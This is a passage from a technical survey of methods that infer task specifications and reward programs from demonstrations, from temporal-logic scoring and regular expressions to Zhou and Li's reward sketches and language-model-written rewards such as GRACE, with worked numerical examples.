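The model multiplies the random agent's probability for a trajectory by φ̄/φ̃ if the trajectory satisfies φ, and by (1 − φ̄)/(1 − φ̃) otherwise. If the rates are 90% and 1%, a satisfying trajectory is 90 times as probable as it would be under random actions, and a violating one about a tenth as probable. Combining the recordings gives the score:

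Pr(φ | M, X, φ̄) ∝ 1[φ̄ ≥ φ̃] · exp( |X| · D_KL( B(φ̄) ‖ B(φ̃) ) )

Here ∝ means "approximately proportional to", M is the model of how actions change states, and |X| is the number of recordings. B(φ̄) is a coin that lands heads with probability φ̄. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart the two coins are:

D_KL = φ̄ ln(φ̄/φ̃) + (1 − φ̄) ln((1 − φ̄)/(1 − φ̃))

The factor 1[φ̄ ≥ φ̃] is 1 if the demonstrator does at least as well as chance and 0 otherwise. Without it, a formula and its negation would score the same. The table gives the exponent for several formulas and ten recordings.

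| Formula | Random agent satisfies it | Recordings that satisfy it | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 100% | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Loose | 50% | 10 of 10 | 6.9 |
| Strict | 1% | 10 of 10 | 46.1 |
| Strict, with one slip | 1% | 9 of 10 | 38.2 |
| Strict, half the time | 1% | 5 of 10 | 16.1 |

All ten recordings satisfy both the loose and the strict formula, but the strict one gets about 10¹⁷ times as much support. A trivially true formula gets none, since random behaviour satisfies it equally well. The score also allows for mistakes, unlike FIRL's hard constraints. A strict formula that only half the recordings satisfy still scores higher than a loose one that all of them satisfy.

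Scoring a formula therefore requires no planning or training, but it does require φ̃. Computing φ̃ exactly is a counting problem with no known efficient algorithm, so the search tries to do it rarely. It uses the fact that some formulas are stricter than others. Take this chain, in which each formula implies the next:

false → "key, then door, never on the carpet" → "key, then door" → "door at some point" → true

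Suppose 0, 7, 10, 10 and 10 recordings satisfy these formulas. Counting them takes little computation. The search starts from "false" and computes φ̃ for a formula only when more recordings satisfy it than satisfy each of its immediate stricter neighbours. In this example, it computes φ̃ only for the second and third formulas. "Door at some point" can't score higher than "key, then door", because the same ten recordings satisfy both and a random agent satisfies the looser one at least as often.

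In the experiment, a robot already had the formula for recharging and avoiding lava. It also had to learn from five demonstrations that, after stepping in water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging. A small grammar over four tile colours generated 930 candidates. The search took about 95 seconds and computed φ̃ for 172 of them. It returned exactly the intended rule, H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)), where yellow is recharging, blue is water and brown is drying. The robot can join this rule to the old formula with "and", whereas the effect of adding two numerical rewards depends on their relative sizes.

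*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) uses one small grid and a grammar chosen by the researchers. One reviewer of the conference submission called the problem toy-sized and objected that performance depends heavily on how the pool of candidates is built.

### Formulas that are too strict

The score works well for ruling out formulas that are too loose, but it is biased towards those that are too strict. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when the same recordings satisfy every formula in a chain, the strictest one scores highest. They also treat all candidates as equally probable beforehand, so longer formulas are not penalised.

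Suppose a carpet lies on the direct route from the key to the door. All ten recordings then also satisfy "key, then carpet, then door". If adding the carpet halves the random agent's rate from 1% to 0.5%, the exponent rises from 46.1 to 53.0, which makes the formula with the unnecessary condition 1,024 times as probable as the one without it. With twenty recordings in the same grid, that factor would be about a million, while recordings in a grid with the carpet off to one side would expose the mistake. The formula "follow one of these ten recorded trajectories exactly" would be more probable than almost any other. The only protection against such formulas is the choice of candidates, and the grammar in the experiment can't express this one.

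The 2018 model also has the weakness that it reweights whole trajectories, including random events, as if the demonstrator could control those events. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces it with a model in which actions can't depend on future random events. A compact encoding of the environment makes the running time polynomial in episode length instead of exponential.

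Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, keep the causal model and add a penalty for size. Their method, DISS, looks for the task φ with the lowest value of

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · h(φ)

where size(φ) is the length of the task's encoding, h(φ) is the negative log-probability of the recordings, and θ sets the balance. The carpet shows roughly what such a penalty does. With ten recordings, the extra condition improves the fit by 6.9, so a size penalty of 8 would keep it out. With twelve recordings in the same grid the improvement is 8.3, and the condition comes back. The penalty helps most when there are few recordings, which is the case DISS addresses.

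DISS searches over automata, with no hand-made pool of formulas. It repeats three steps:

1. Propose a small automaton that agrees with a set of trajectories labelled as successes or failures. The set starts empty.
2. Use a planner to work out how an agent with this task would probably act, and find where the recordings depart from that.
3. Choose an imagined trajectory that branches off at such a point, reverse its label, and add it to the set.

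For example, if the current guess is "recharge and avoid lava", a wet agent's detour to a drying tile is surprising when it could have taken a direct route to the recharging tile. DISS labels the direct route a failure, so the next automaton has to reject it.

The researchers tested DISS on an eight-by-eight grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent down. Given the rule about lava and recharging and one unfinished demonstration, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. It clearly outperformed both a search that enumerated automata from smallest to largest and a version of itself that chose branching points at random. But DISS spent most of its computing time in an inner loop, planning for each new automaton. The automata it found also differed from the true one, mostly on sequences that the grid and the 15-step limit made impossible to tell apart.

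### Templates for ordered tasks

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, also 2018) narrows the search differently, by building formulas from three kinds of clause: a condition always holds, the agent eventually completes a subtask, or one subtask comes before another. The search then only has to choose which clauses to include.

Their method needs no model of the environment, because it assumes that each clause is as likely to be true as false instead of computing how often a random agent satisfies a formula. The chance of satisfying a formula with N clauses is then 1/2^N, so each additional clause that a recording satisfies doubles that recording's likelihood. If ten recordings all satisfy one additional clause, their combined likelihood rises by a factor of 1,024, the same as in the carpet example.

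The prior probability of a formula depends on how its subtasks are ordered. The first prior allows only a single sequence of all the subtasks, the second allows several separate sequences, and the third allows trees in which a subtask precedes everything below it. The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes random changes to a formula and tends to keep those that raise its probability. It draws 10,000 samples and returns a probability for each formula it finds.

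Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) give fuller results in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. In a simulated world, an agent visited points of interest and avoided five threats that moved between demonstrations. When it had to visit four points in a fixed order, the clause-counting likelihood did better than one that depends only on whether each demonstration satisfies the formula. The simpler likelihood favoured short, uninformative formulas. The prior with separate sequences eventually recovered the exact formula, but the prior with trees still had not after 30 demonstrations. In two tasks with five points and looser ordering, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable.

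Inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. The researchers compared their method with TempLogIn, an earlier algorithm that tries all formulas of one length before moving to the next. Limited to three clauses, TempLogIn took 33 minutes and found none of the intended rules. With five clauses, it did not finish in 24 hours.

In the real-world test, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table with eight pieces of tableware. The true formula required them to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece the meal called for, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the separate-sequences prior, this formula was always among the top five. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon. Nobody had asked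 for that order, but only four demonstrations violated it.

Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between inferred and true formulas, where similarity is the number of clauses the two formulas share divided by the number of distinct clauses across both. The true dinner-table formula has twelve clauses by their count, so an inferred formula with all twelve and one false clause still scores 12/13, or 92%. A robot following the fork rule would set the table acceptably, but the rule would mislead someone reading the formula to learn what the participants cared about.

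### Regular expressions

A *regular expression* is a pattern for strings of symbols. In the 2020 workshop paper *Language Inference for Reward Learning*, Xiang Fu, Tao Chen and colleagues write each trajectory as a string and search for a pattern that describes the successful ones. In their crafting world, W stands for collecting wood, I for collecting iron, S for using the crafting station and G for collecting a gem. The expression (WI|II)SGG* means "collect wood and iron, or two pieces of iron, then craft a tool, then collect one or more gems", so it matches WISG and IISGG.

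Their method, RERL, requires an expression to match every positive trajectory and no negative ones, which are examples of how not to do the task. Each symbol and operator has a cost, and RERL searches for the lowest-cost expression that meets this requirement. The researchers took the search from a system for automata homework. In principle, the reward averages over several expressions that meet the requirement, weighted by exp(−cost). The experiments used only the lowest-cost one, so the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

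The negative trajectories rule out patterns that match everything, and the cost discourages patterns that only list the recordings. If every symbol costs 1 and brackets cost 0, the list WISG|IISGG costs 10 and (WI|II)SGG* costs 9. Adding a third recording, WISGGG, raises the list's cost to 17 but leaves the pattern's at 9. Varied demonstrations therefore favour the general pattern. The 2018 score, by contrast, does not penalise a formula for its length.

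The researchers tested RERL on five crafting tasks and five tasks that required collecting objects in a particular order, with 6, 10 or 14 labelled trajectories. Each method had to pick out the successful trajectories among all those possible in new environments. RERL beat two recurrent neural networks on most tasks. On more than half of the tasks, the networks did no better than RERL even with twice as much data. RERL also beat them in Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, where some successful runs were wasteful. The neural baselines were sequence models, not IRL methods such as GAIL or AIRL. The 2D tests measured whether a method recognises success, not whether an agent can learn from the reward.

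In the crafting tasks, extra trajectories chosen at random helped little, but letting RERL propose trajectories for the demonstrator to label helped a lot. One would expect this if several patterns fit the recordings and differ only on unusual cases. The object-collecting tasks showed no such benefit.

Because RERL has to fit every label, one wrong label can exclude the correct expression. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) learns temporal logic specifications from uncertain demonstrations. It cites an earlier method that infers formulas from noisy data with MaxSAT, which satisfies as many constraints as possible rather than requiring all of them to hold.

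### Supplied events and yes-or-no rewards

All of this work requires someone to define the basic events before the search begins. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues supply tile colours. Shah and colleagues supply a function that turns raw states into true-or-false statements, which for the dinner table required motion capture and a region of acceptable positions for each piece. RERL's crafting world has a letter for each object. In the collecting world, RERL instead reads shape, size and colour, which were also chosen by hand.

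*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) automates part of this step. A person or a language model proposes labels such as "ball rolls over obstacle", and an evolutionary search writes a program to detect each one in a physics simulation. The search favours detectors that give similar output on similar trajectories and add something to the existing library. Memery and Subr use the detectors to design rewards from goals stated in English, but the same detectors could supply events for reward inference.

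The other shared limit is that a trajectory either satisfies the formula or fails it. A 12-step route to the door and a 200-step route both receive a reward of 1, so these formulas can't express the Door-Key program's penalty of 0.1 per step. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that the formulas can't encode "run as fast as possible" directly, but argue that a yes-or-no task can often produce the same behaviour. If a runner risks losing at every moment, "win the race" gives a reason to hurry. This works when delay endangers success, but not for a driver who would accept a slower route to save fuel, because both routes reach the destination and the formula can't specify how much extra time is worth saving a given amount of fuel.

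*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) relaxes the yes-or-no limit by using monitors that keep a running numerical value for a temporal formula and calculate rewards from it during the task. An agent can then earn partial credit, but someone has to write the formula first.

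## Reward programs completed from demonstrations, 2021 and 2022

Temporal formulas and regular expressions can express the order of events, but they give every success the same reward. In two papers, Zhou and Li instead have a person write the structure of the reward program as a sketch, with holes for the numbers. The method then infers those numbers from demonstrations. They divide the work this way because people can usually name the milestones of a task but struggle to decide how much reward each one should earn.

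One of their examples shows why it is hard to choose a bonus for reaching a milestone. Suppose an agent can reach a goal directly, which works in 10% of attempts, or by way of the milestone. It reaches the milestone in 80% of attempts but gets from there to the goal only 5% of the time, so this route works in just 4% of attempts. A bonus for the milestone would arrive often and draw the agent to the worse route, but a reward for the goal alone would arrive too rarely to guide it. The right bonus depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know. Demonstrations help because a competent demonstrator will mostly take the better route.

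### The Door-Key sketch

In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, the sketch for the eight-by-eight Door-Key grid has five holes, written ?1 to ?5. In Python-like form:

```
def reward(traj):                       # all steps so far
    event = label(traj[-1])             # what just happened
    if event == "reach_goal":   return ?1
    if event == "unlock_door":  return ?2
    if event == "close_door":
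        return 0 if ?3 * count("close_door", traj) + ?2 < 0 else ?3
    if event == "pick_up_key":
        return 0 if count("unlock_door", traj) > 0 else ?4
    if event == "drop_key":
        return 0 if count("unlock_door", traj) > 0 else ?5
    return 0
```

The person also supplies the function `label`, which names the event in the latest step. Three of the five branches look at earlier steps. Picking up or dropping the key affects the reward only before the agent has unlocked the door, because the key has no use afterwards. Closing the door carries a penalty only until the penalties add up to the reward for unlocking it. Zhou and Li added this limit because an agent early in training opens and closes doors almost at random, and heavy penalties could teach it to avoid the door.

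Suppose the holes are ?1 = 10, ?2 = 3, ?3 = −0.5, ?4 = 2 and ?5 = −2. An agent that picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again, unlocks the door, closes it, drops the key and eventually reaches the goal gets rewards of 2, −2, 2, 3, −0.5, 0 and 10, a total of 14.5. It loses 2 the first time it drops the key and nothing the second time. If it kept closing the door, it would lose a total of 3 over the first six times and nothing the seventh time.

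The hole ?3 appears in the test as well as in the result, so the reward is not a weighted sum of the holes. Zhou and Li consider this a major difference from the linear rewards used in earlier IRL.

### Symbolic constraints on the holes

Changing ?5 from −2 to −1 brings back the key-dropping loop, in which the agent gains 1 per cycle. Even with the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhou and Li use in training, 100 steps of the loop are worth about 32, while finishing the task is worth at most 15.

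The person can rule this out with a *symbolic constraint*, a condition that the hole values must satisfy. The Door-Key constraint has five parts:

| Intention | Condition |
|---|---|
| Nothing is worth more than the goal | ?1 ≥ each of ?2 to ?5 |
| Only the goal is worth more than unlocking the door | ?2 ≥ each of ?3 to ?5 |
| Picking up and dropping the key brings no profit | ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 |
| Closing the door brings no reward | ?3 ≤ 0 |
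| The penalty for closing the door is mild | ?2 + ?3 ≥ 0 |

The values 2 and −1 add up to 1, so they violate the third condition. With 2 and −2, repeating the loop forever is worth only about 1 after discounting, less than the 2 for picking up the key once and keeping it. The condition removes the loop from every layout of the grid, even without a relevant demonstration, but someone has to think of the loop before they can write the condition.

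Both papers print the last condition as ?2 + ?3 ≤ 0. This is probably a misprint, because it would make the penalty at least as large as the reward for unlocking, while the text says the condition limits the penalty. It would also defeat the purpose of the sketch's test, which would then cancel the penalty the first time the agent closed the door unless the penalty and reward were equal in size.

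The constraint rules out some values for the holes but leaves many possible. Setting every hole to zero satisfies all five conditions, and so does multiplying any valid set of values by ten. The demonstrations are therefore needed to choose among the remaining values.

### How the method infers the values

Zhou and Li search for the most likely program whose optimal trajectories a discriminator cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. They use "optimal" as in maximum entropy IRL, where trajectories with less than the highest reward are still possible but less likely. If a completed program l gives trajectory τ a total reward of l(τ), the trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(l(τ)) times a factor for random transitions.

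The discriminator has the form that Fu and colleagues introduced, except that a neural network f replaces the candidate reward and exp(l) replaces the other policy's probability. The estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator is therefore exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(l)), which is one half when f and l are equal. Training adjusts f so that the discriminator labels steps correctly, while the search looks for programs that make it label them incorrectly.

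The method trains the network f, an agent and a *sampler* together. The sampler is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over hole values, with a mean and a variance for each hole. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the agent and record its trajectories.
2. Complete the sketch with the sampler's mean values, and use the resulting reward to train the agent a little further.
3. Draw 16 sets of hole values from the sampler and calculate the rewards that each completed program gives to the recorded trajectories.
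4. Adjust f so that it distinguishes the demonstrator's steps from the agent's more reliably.
5. Shift the sampler towards the programs that most often cause wrong labels.

The method trains a single agent throughout, rather than running reinforcement learning separately for each candidate. To reduce the work in step 3, Zhou and Li run the slow parts of the sketch, such as counting past events, once per trajectory with the holes left blank, then fill the holes with each of the 16 sets of values.

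The sampler replaces gradients through the program, because the expected score of the sampled programs changes smoothly with the sampler's mean even where a single program's score jumps. Suppose the sampler for ?5 has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and it draws −2, which scores −1, and 0, which scores −3. The direction of improvement for the mean is the average of each draw's distance from the mean times its score:

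½ · [(−1)(−1) + (1)(−3)] = −1

The result is negative, so the mean moves down, towards the better draw. The calculation uses only the program's scores, so it would work equally well for a program with many `if` statements.

Two further terms affect the sampler. One rewards a spread-out distribution, so that the sampler doesn't settle on a single set of values too early. The other enforces the symbolic constraint. A Gaussian gives every value some probability, so it can't fully exclude programs that violate the constraint. Zhou and Li instead apply a very large penalty when the mean violates it. Individual draws may still violate the constraint, but the agent trains only on the mean.

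*Self-normalised importance sampling* makes it possible to score 16 programs with one agent. The score of a program depends on how the discriminator labels the trajectories which that program favours, but the recorded trajectories come from an agent trained on the sampler's mean values. Zhou and Li correct for this by weighting each trajectory:

weight of τ = exp(l(τ)) / π(τ)

Here π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the agent's policy gave to its actions. Trajectories get large weights if the program gives them high reward and the agent seldom produces them. The factor for random transitions cancels out, so the method needs no model of the environment. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, which is the "self-normalised" part, also removes the unknown sum Z.

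Suppose the agent's policy gives three trajectories probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and a candidate program gives them totals of 0, 1 and 2. The weights are 50, 136 and 739, which become 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 when divided by their sum. Most of the score then depends on the third trajectory. If the agent never produces the trajectories to which a candidate gives high totals, weighting can't make up for their absence, and the score will be unreliable.

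Zhou and Li prove that a variant with two separate batches of trajectories becomes accurate as the batches grow. The guarantee depends on the square of the lowest probability that the policy gives to any possible trajectory. If the policy gives each action a probability of at least 0.1, the probability of a 20-step trajectory could be as low as 10⁻²⁰, and its square as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. The theorem therefore guarantees little about accuracy with batches of a practical size.

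The method also scores trajectories with a slightly different reward from the one that trains the agent. For exp(l) to behave like a probability, l can't be positive, yet the sketch gives positive rewards for milestones. The sampler therefore also learns a constant, which the method subtracts from each step's reward when scoring. The agent trains without this subtraction. Subtracting a constant from every step favours short trajectories, so the two rewards can rank the same behaviour differently.

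### Experiments in three grid worlds

Zhou and Li used three MiniGrid tasks, with ten demonstrations each. In all three, the agent sees at most a seven-by-seven area in front of it, and the environment gives its default reward only at the end of a successful run. In KeyCorridor, the agent searches unlocked rooms for a key, then unlocks the last room to get a ball. It can hold only one object, so it has to drop the key before picking up the ball. In ObstructedMaze, most rooms are locked, boxes hide the keys, and green balls block the doors.

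| Task | Layout used for inference | Holes | Larger layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-Key | 8×8 | 5 | 16×16 |
| KeyCorridor | 7×7 | 8 | 10×10 and 16×16 |
| ObstructedMaze | 2 rooms | 12 | 9 rooms |

They compared their method with GAIL and with GAN-GCL, another adversarial neural method. They also trained agents on the default reward alone with three algorithms: PPO, a standard choice; RIDE, which adds a bonus for actions that change the surroundings; and AGAC, an exploration method with the best earlier results on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. They measured performance by the average default reward per run, which can't exceed 1, and plotted it against the number of *frames*, or steps taken in the environment.

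On Door-Key, the method reached a high average in fewer frames than PPO or AGAC with the default reward, while RIDE, GAIL and GAN-GCL stayed near zero. It also needed fewer frames than AGAC on the other two tasks, and both neural IRL methods failed on KeyCorridor. With one demonstration instead of ten, the method reached an average of 0.8 on Door-Key in about the same number of frames, and its performance on KeyCorridor didn't drop. On ObstructedMaze, six demonstrations worked about as well as ten, but performance dropped sharply with fewer.

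In larger layouts (the 16×16 Door-Key grid, both larger corridors and the nine-room maze), new agents trained on the completed programs also learned in fewer frames than agents trained on the default reward. Zhou and Li note that the KeyCorridor program suits larger layouts only if the number of doors stays similar, because its hole values fix the maximum number of doors that the agent gets rewards for opening.

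The comparison with GAIL and GAN-GCL mainly measures the value of the sketch. The neural methods had to work out from the agent's limited view that keys and doors matter, while the sketch named the events and said when they count. A more informative test kept the sketch and replaced the inferred values with random ones that satisfied the constraint. The researchers tried three random sets per task in the larger layouts:

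- On Door-Key, all three random sets beat the default reward, and the inferred values did better still.
- On the 10×10 KeyCorridor, agents with random values needed more frames than agents with the default reward, while the inferred values gave the fastest learning.
- In the nine-room ObstructedMaze, the random values worked well early in training, but performance later tended to decline. With the inferred values it did not.

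The demonstrations supplied useful numbers, at least on the two harder tasks. On Door-Key, the sketch and constraint were already enough to beat the default reward. When Zhou and Li removed the constraint from the 8×8 Door-Key task, the method only matched PPO with the default reward. They call this strong evidence for the algorithm, and it does show that demonstrations can replace a signal that the task is complete. It also means that the method's advantage over the default reward on this task came from the constraint.

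These results all measure how well an agent learns the task, which is how one would judge a designed reward. They don't show that the inferred values match those in the demonstrator's reward. A researcher could test this by choosing the hole values, training a demonstrator on the resulting reward, and checking whether the method recovers those values from the demonstrator's trajectories. Neither paper includes such a test.

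### Symbolic reward machines

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) applies the same idea to automata. An ordinary reward machine moves between a few internal states, such as "before finding the key" and "before unlocking". Each transition has a condition about the current step and a fixed reward. In a *symbolic* reward machine, the condition can be any true-or-false test on the whole trajectory so far, and the reward can be calculated from that trajectory. The condition and the reward can each contain holes. If no transition applies, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

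The agent doesn't observe the machine's state, so its reward can depend on things it can't currently see. For each task, the researchers tried agents with and without recurrent memory and reported whichever did better.

The KeyCorridor machine shows what calculations on the trajectory add. The agent should open doors to look for the key, but a fixed reward for each door would encourage it to open doors forever. The machine therefore counts the doors opened before the agent finds the key, and stops rewarding them when

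count × (penalty for closing a door − reward for opening one) + reward for finding the key

is no longer positive. With a reward of 0.2 for opening a door, −0.05 for closing one and 1 for finding the key, this is 0.25 after three doors and 0 after four, so only the first three earn a reward. When the agent finds the key, the machine deducts what it has already given for doors. An agent that opened three doors gets 0.6 for them and 0.4 for the key, while one that found the key without opening a rewarded door gets 1. Exploration brings part of the reward forward without increasing the total.

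Zhou and Li tested the effect of these additions with hand-picked values. Agents trained on an ordinary reward machine for KeyCorridor had no success after 5 million steps. Agents began to succeed once the counters were added, with the values unchanged. Adjusting two of the values by hand improved the results further, and the inferred values performed best. The first improvement came from the change in structure alone, so inferring values for a machine without counters could not have produced it.

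### Hierarchical Bayesian inference

The method again starts from a symbolic constraint and a few demonstrations, and infers a Gaussian distribution over the hole values. The formal problem definition is the usual one for IRL. Setting every hole to zero would also satisfy it, so the choice of values depends on the probabilistic model.

The model is called hierarchical because it has two layers. The hole values determine the reward the machine gives at each step. A hidden sequence of rewards equals the machine's rewards plus random noise, and the discriminator uses this noisy sequence to label steps as the demonstrator's or the agent's. The neural network f estimates the hidden rewards. It has to separate the demonstrator's steps from the agent's while staying close to the machine's rewards, and the sampler has to find hole values that bring the machine's rewards close to f's estimates.

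The sampler measures closeness by the squared error between the machine's rewards and the network's. This measure doesn't need the importance weights of the 2021 method, so a single heavily weighted trajectory can't dominate the score. The procedure resembles fitting a formula to a learned reward by symbolic regression, except that the person has fixed the formula and the network keeps changing to fit it.

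The approach inherits a weakness of that kind of regression. According to the paper's proof, f equals the log-probability of the demonstrator's action in the ideal case. Suppose a demonstrator at the door unlocks it with probability 0.9, and when walking chooses between two equally good moves with probability 0.5 each. The log-probabilities are −0.11 and −0.69, so if walking counts as zero, the value for unlocking is about 0.59. If the demonstrator habitually took the same one of the two moves with probability 0.9, the value for unlocking would be zero. The value therefore measures how predictable the demonstrator is at the door compared with elsewhere, not how much the demonstrator wants the door open. The constraint and the pull between f and the machine both change this calculation, but neither removes the problem.

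The main results match those from 2021. With ten demonstrations per task, agents learned the three small layouts in fewer frames than PPO or AGAC needed with the default reward, and GAIL, GAN-GCL and RIDE again stayed near zero. A single demonstration was enough on all three tasks, including ObstructedMaze, where agents reached an average of at least 0.7. The 2021 method needed about six demonstrations on that task. The improvement may come from the new inference method, but the machines also differ from the earlier sketches.

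In the larger layouts, agents again learned faster with the completed machines than with the default reward, though the evidence on KeyCorridor is mixed. The main text reports that agents needed significantly fewer frames. But according to the appendix, agents with inferred values needed about as many frames in the 10×10 corridor as agents with the default reward, while those with random values learned nothing.

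### Structure from a person, values from demonstrations

Without a constraint, the 2022 method learned Door-Key more slowly and failed on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. Zhou and Li then tried a weaker constraint that gave only the sign of each value, such as "the penalty for dropping an unused key is not positive". This restored performance, and on KeyCorridor it worked faster than the full constraint, which had apparently excluded some good values. So on the harder tasks, the demonstrations helped determine how large each reward should be, but only after a person had said which events were good or bad.

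The choice of structure also mattered, and Zhou and Li made it themselves rather than inferring it from the demonstrations. For ObstructedMaze, they designed three machines. The most elaborate, SRM1, revises past rewards. When the agent unlocks a door, SRM1 cancels the rewards given since the previous unlocking for opening boxes and moving balls and keys, then gives new rewards only to the steps that led to unlocking this door. If the agent opened three boxes, only opening the one with the right key still earns a reward. The other two machines don't revise past rewards.

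SRM1 gave the best results in the two-room maze where Zhou and Li inferred the values, but it did worse than both simpler machines in the nine-room maze. The researchers suggest that SRM1's rewards become too sparse there. They used SRM2, one of the simpler machines, for the transfer result in the main text.

These papers provide evidence that demonstrations can fill in five to twelve numbers, given a good program and some knowledge of the signs, but not that a method could discover the program. Suppose the Door-Key sketch had no line for dropping the key. The agent would earn ?4 each time it picked up the key again. The inference could not add the missing line, so it could stop this only by setting ?4 to zero or less, which would also remove the reward for first fetching the key.

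Zhou and Li do not search over structures because, they write, searching the program space directly "is a combinatorial problem and can easily become intractable". A rough count supports them. Suppose each of the five Door-Key events could give its reward unconditionally, only if a particular one of the five events had already happened, or only if that event had not. Each event would then have eleven options, giving 11⁵, or 161,051, possible sketches. This method would have to train a separate agent in the environment for each sketch while the sampler looked for values. Both papers list reducing the human effort in design as future work. From 2023, other researchers used language models to write the structure as well.

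## Language models that write candidate rewards, 2023 to 2026

A search over sketches quickly becomes unmanageable, as the count of 161,051 for Door-Key suggests. A language model trained on code can skip most of that space by proposing whole programs like those people write. Given a few recordings of an agent fetching a key and opening a door, its first program will probably refer to both the key and the door. Researchers began using models this way in 2023, though at first to design rewards for tasks they could already describe or score.

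### Reward code for known tasks

In Eureka, the 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, a language model receives a task description and the environment's code and writes a batch of reward functions. A separate reinforcement learning run trains an agent on each one. The model then receives the reward whose agent did best on the task, along with feedback from training, and writes the next batch. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka with GPT-4 designed rewards at the level of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, including spinning a pen.

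Eureka and its recent descendants need a task score to decide which rewards to keep, so they depend on knowing the task's goal in advance. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use forward speed as the score for a simulated ant, for example, and success rate for two-handed manipulation. When they re-ran Eureka with a newer model, Qwen3-Max, its rewards beat the benchmark designers' rewards on four of six robot tasks. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far, whereas Eureka revises only the best of the latest batch. On a scale where the designers' rewards score 1 and a bare success signal scores 0, R2E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46.

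Code as Reward (Venuto and colleagues, 2024) turns feedback from a vision-language model into reward code. It doesn't need the true reward, but Sapora and colleagues point out that it depends on task descriptions or goal states and on a hand-written pipeline.

*InterEvolve* (2026), which evolves rewards for humanoid robots, also starts from a written request and a program that checks success. A language model chooses the reward terms and the stages of the task, and a numerical optimiser called CMA-ES then tunes the constants without changing that structure. Zhou and Li's method divides the work similarly, but a person does the language model's part. *InterEvolve*'s method could work for inference if a score based on trajectories replaced the success check.

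### How GRACE searches for a reward

GRACE uses demonstrations where Eureka uses a task score. Its search has five steps:

1. A language model reads a sample of the demonstrator's trajectories along with trajectories from a random policy, and writes the first reward programs in Python.
2. Each program gives a reward to every stored state. Its fitness measures how well these rewards separate the demonstrator's states from the others.
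3. The search draws parent programs at random, favouring those with high fitness. For each parent, the model receives the code, a sample of states that the program misjudged, and the rewards it gave them. The model then writes a corrected version.
4. The fittest programs, old and new, survive to the next generation. The listed settings are a population of 20 and 100 generations.
5. PPO trains an agent on the fittest reward for a limited number of steps. The agent's trajectories become new negative trajectories, and the search returns to step 2.

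If the first program for the key-and-door grid rewards the agent for holding the key, the agent will fetch the key and stand still. After step 5, the next prompt can list the states where this happens as mistakes, and the language model can revise the program to require reaching the goal tile. Random mutation of an expression tree would find that change only by chance.

Step 5 also has the drawback that the agent's states still count as negative even when they come to resemble the demonstrator's as the agent improves. In GAIL, this resemblance is the intended end point, but a search for rewards that better separate the agent from the demonstrator might start rewarding accidental differences between them. On MuJoCo, Sapora and colleagues revise the reward only if its fitness on the new trajectories is low. That rule may not prevent the problem, because a successful agent's states earn high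 rewards, which lowers the fitness.

Before the search begins, the model can also identify which of the demonstrator's states solve the task. The rest are then added to the negative examples. In Door-Key, the state where the agent reaches the goal would be a positive example, and the state where it picks up the key would be a negative one. This suits tasks defined by their end state, but it would lose information about a demonstrator who cares about the route, such as a driver who avoids motorways.

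GRACE searches a far larger space than the earlier methods. Its programs can store information between steps and reset at each episode, so rewards can depend on history. Unlike the scores used by DISS and RERL, its fitness function does not penalise length, so a program could memorise the demonstrator's states and score perfectly on them. Sapora and colleagues check for this by testing rewards on trajectories that the search never used. They say that the rewards' symbolic form has an implicit regularising effect, and they attribute GRACE's ability to learn from few examples to the language model's prior knowledge.

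### Reshaping a reward that is hard to learn from

A reward can separate success from failure perfectly and still come too rarely for an agent to learn from. When a reward separates the stored states well but the agent trained on it performs poorly, Sapora and colleagues add another round of revision. They give the language model complete demonstrator trajectories with the reward for each state, and instruct it to make the reward rise steadily along them.

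In OpenTwoDoors, a BabyAI task in which the agent must open two doors in order, agents trained on the first version of the reward got stuck. Agents trained on later versions learned much faster and reached a higher final success rate.

The researchers don't specify how they decide that an agent has done poorly. Their plot for OpenTwoDoors shows the true success rate, which someone with only recordings could not measure. That person could compare the agent's return under the inferred reward with the demonstrator's. A much lower return would be evidence of poor shaping. If the agent matched or beat the demonstrator's return while behaving differently, that would suggest the reward was wrong.

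### Two different fitness scores

Sapora and colleagues define fitness, f(r), as the discriminator score from adversarial IRL, which adds an average of log D to an average of log(1 − D). D lies between 0 and 1, so both logarithms are negative and f can't exceed 0. Yet they report a fitness of 1.0, which they say means that every demonstrator state gets a higher reward than every negative state. The reported number must therefore be a separation accuracy, and their plots label it as accuracy.

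The two scores can rank rewards differently. The table gives both scores for four simple rewards, assuming the other policy chooses among four actions at random.

| Reward for the demonstrator's final state | Reward for every other state | Separation accuracy | f(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 1.0 | −0.19 |
| −1.39 | −1.39 | No separation | −1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.70 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.0 | −10.39 |

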